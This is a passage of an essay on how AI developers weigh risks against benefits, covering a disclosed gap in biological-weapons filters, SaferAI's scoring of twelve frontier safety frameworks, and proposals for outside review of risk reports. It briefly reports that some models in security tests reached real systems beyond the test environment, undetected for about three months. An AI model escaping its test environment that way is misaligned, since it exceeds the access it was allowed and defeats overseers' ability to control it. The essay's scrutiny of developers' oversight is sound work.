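A developer can also judge honestly and still get the facts wrong. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months without its filters against biological weapons. The filters were missing because the work of the roughly 50,000 people involved had been labeled internal. Anthropic's February report had listed such filters among its protections, though the gap probably already existed. The company's main worry was that it might have made similar mistakes elsewhere. If so, it underestimated the remaining risk when it compared risks with benefits, even if it weighed the benefits fairly.

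Outsiders have raised the same concern about Anthropic's security tests, in which some models reached real systems beyond the test environment. In a letter to the company, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, pointed out that the first incident had gone unnoticed for about three months (Rep. Casar's office, 2026). Anthropic began to review its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Casar's office objected that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have discovered the problem.

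In Anthropic's favour, critics know about many of these failures because the company chose to publish them. Mowshowitz was sceptical of the Risk Reports at first but came to value them for this reason. If the public punished every admission, developers would admit less. But reporting mistakes does not show that a company's decisions were right, and a company can report only the mistakes it finds.

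### What SaferAI found in twelve frameworks

Other companies have the same problem as Anthropic. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52 per cent.

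Almost none of the companies set numerical limits on the risk they would tolerate, and most did not specify which capabilities would make them pause development. This makes it hard to check how they weigh benefits. A developer that has never said how much risk is too much can claim that the benefits justify nearly any risk, and nobody can show that it has broken its own rule.

SaferAI scored only what companies had written, so a company with a poor document may still make careful decisions. Meta and Anthropic have also rewritten their frameworks since then, but the new versions do not clearly solve the problem SaferAI identified. Meta now allows development to continue at the level where it used to stop, and Anthropic presents its most demanding standards as recommendations for the whole industry and does not commit to meeting them alone.

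### How outsiders could check the weighing

Anthropic's policy already requires an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers models that have crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. Anthropic announced in November that it had met the automated research threshold, so these reviews may soon become routine.

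The reviewers have to say whether the report contains enough information about the risks, whether its reasoning is sound, where they disagree and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. They could challenge the claimed benefits when they comment on the reasoning, but the policy does not require them to check those benefits separately. A reviewer who is an expert in dangerous capabilities may also know little about whether a model has helped doctors or charities. Anthropic could add an economist or a public health specialist to the review.

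A developer could also write a short risk-benefit determination before each major release. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic would have compared at least three options: no release, release to selected defenders and release to everyone. It would have estimated how many flaws defenders could fix under each option, what attackers could do and what other users would lose by waiting. It could also have stated in advance which results would lead it to widen access or withdraw the model. The developer would have to keep some details secret but could show them to a reviewer.

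A document that records a model's predicted benefits would be useful mainly a year later, when anyone could compare them with the actual benefits. It would not make the developer impartial, but a developer that had repeatedly promised more than its models delivered would find it harder to use the same promises to justify the next risk.
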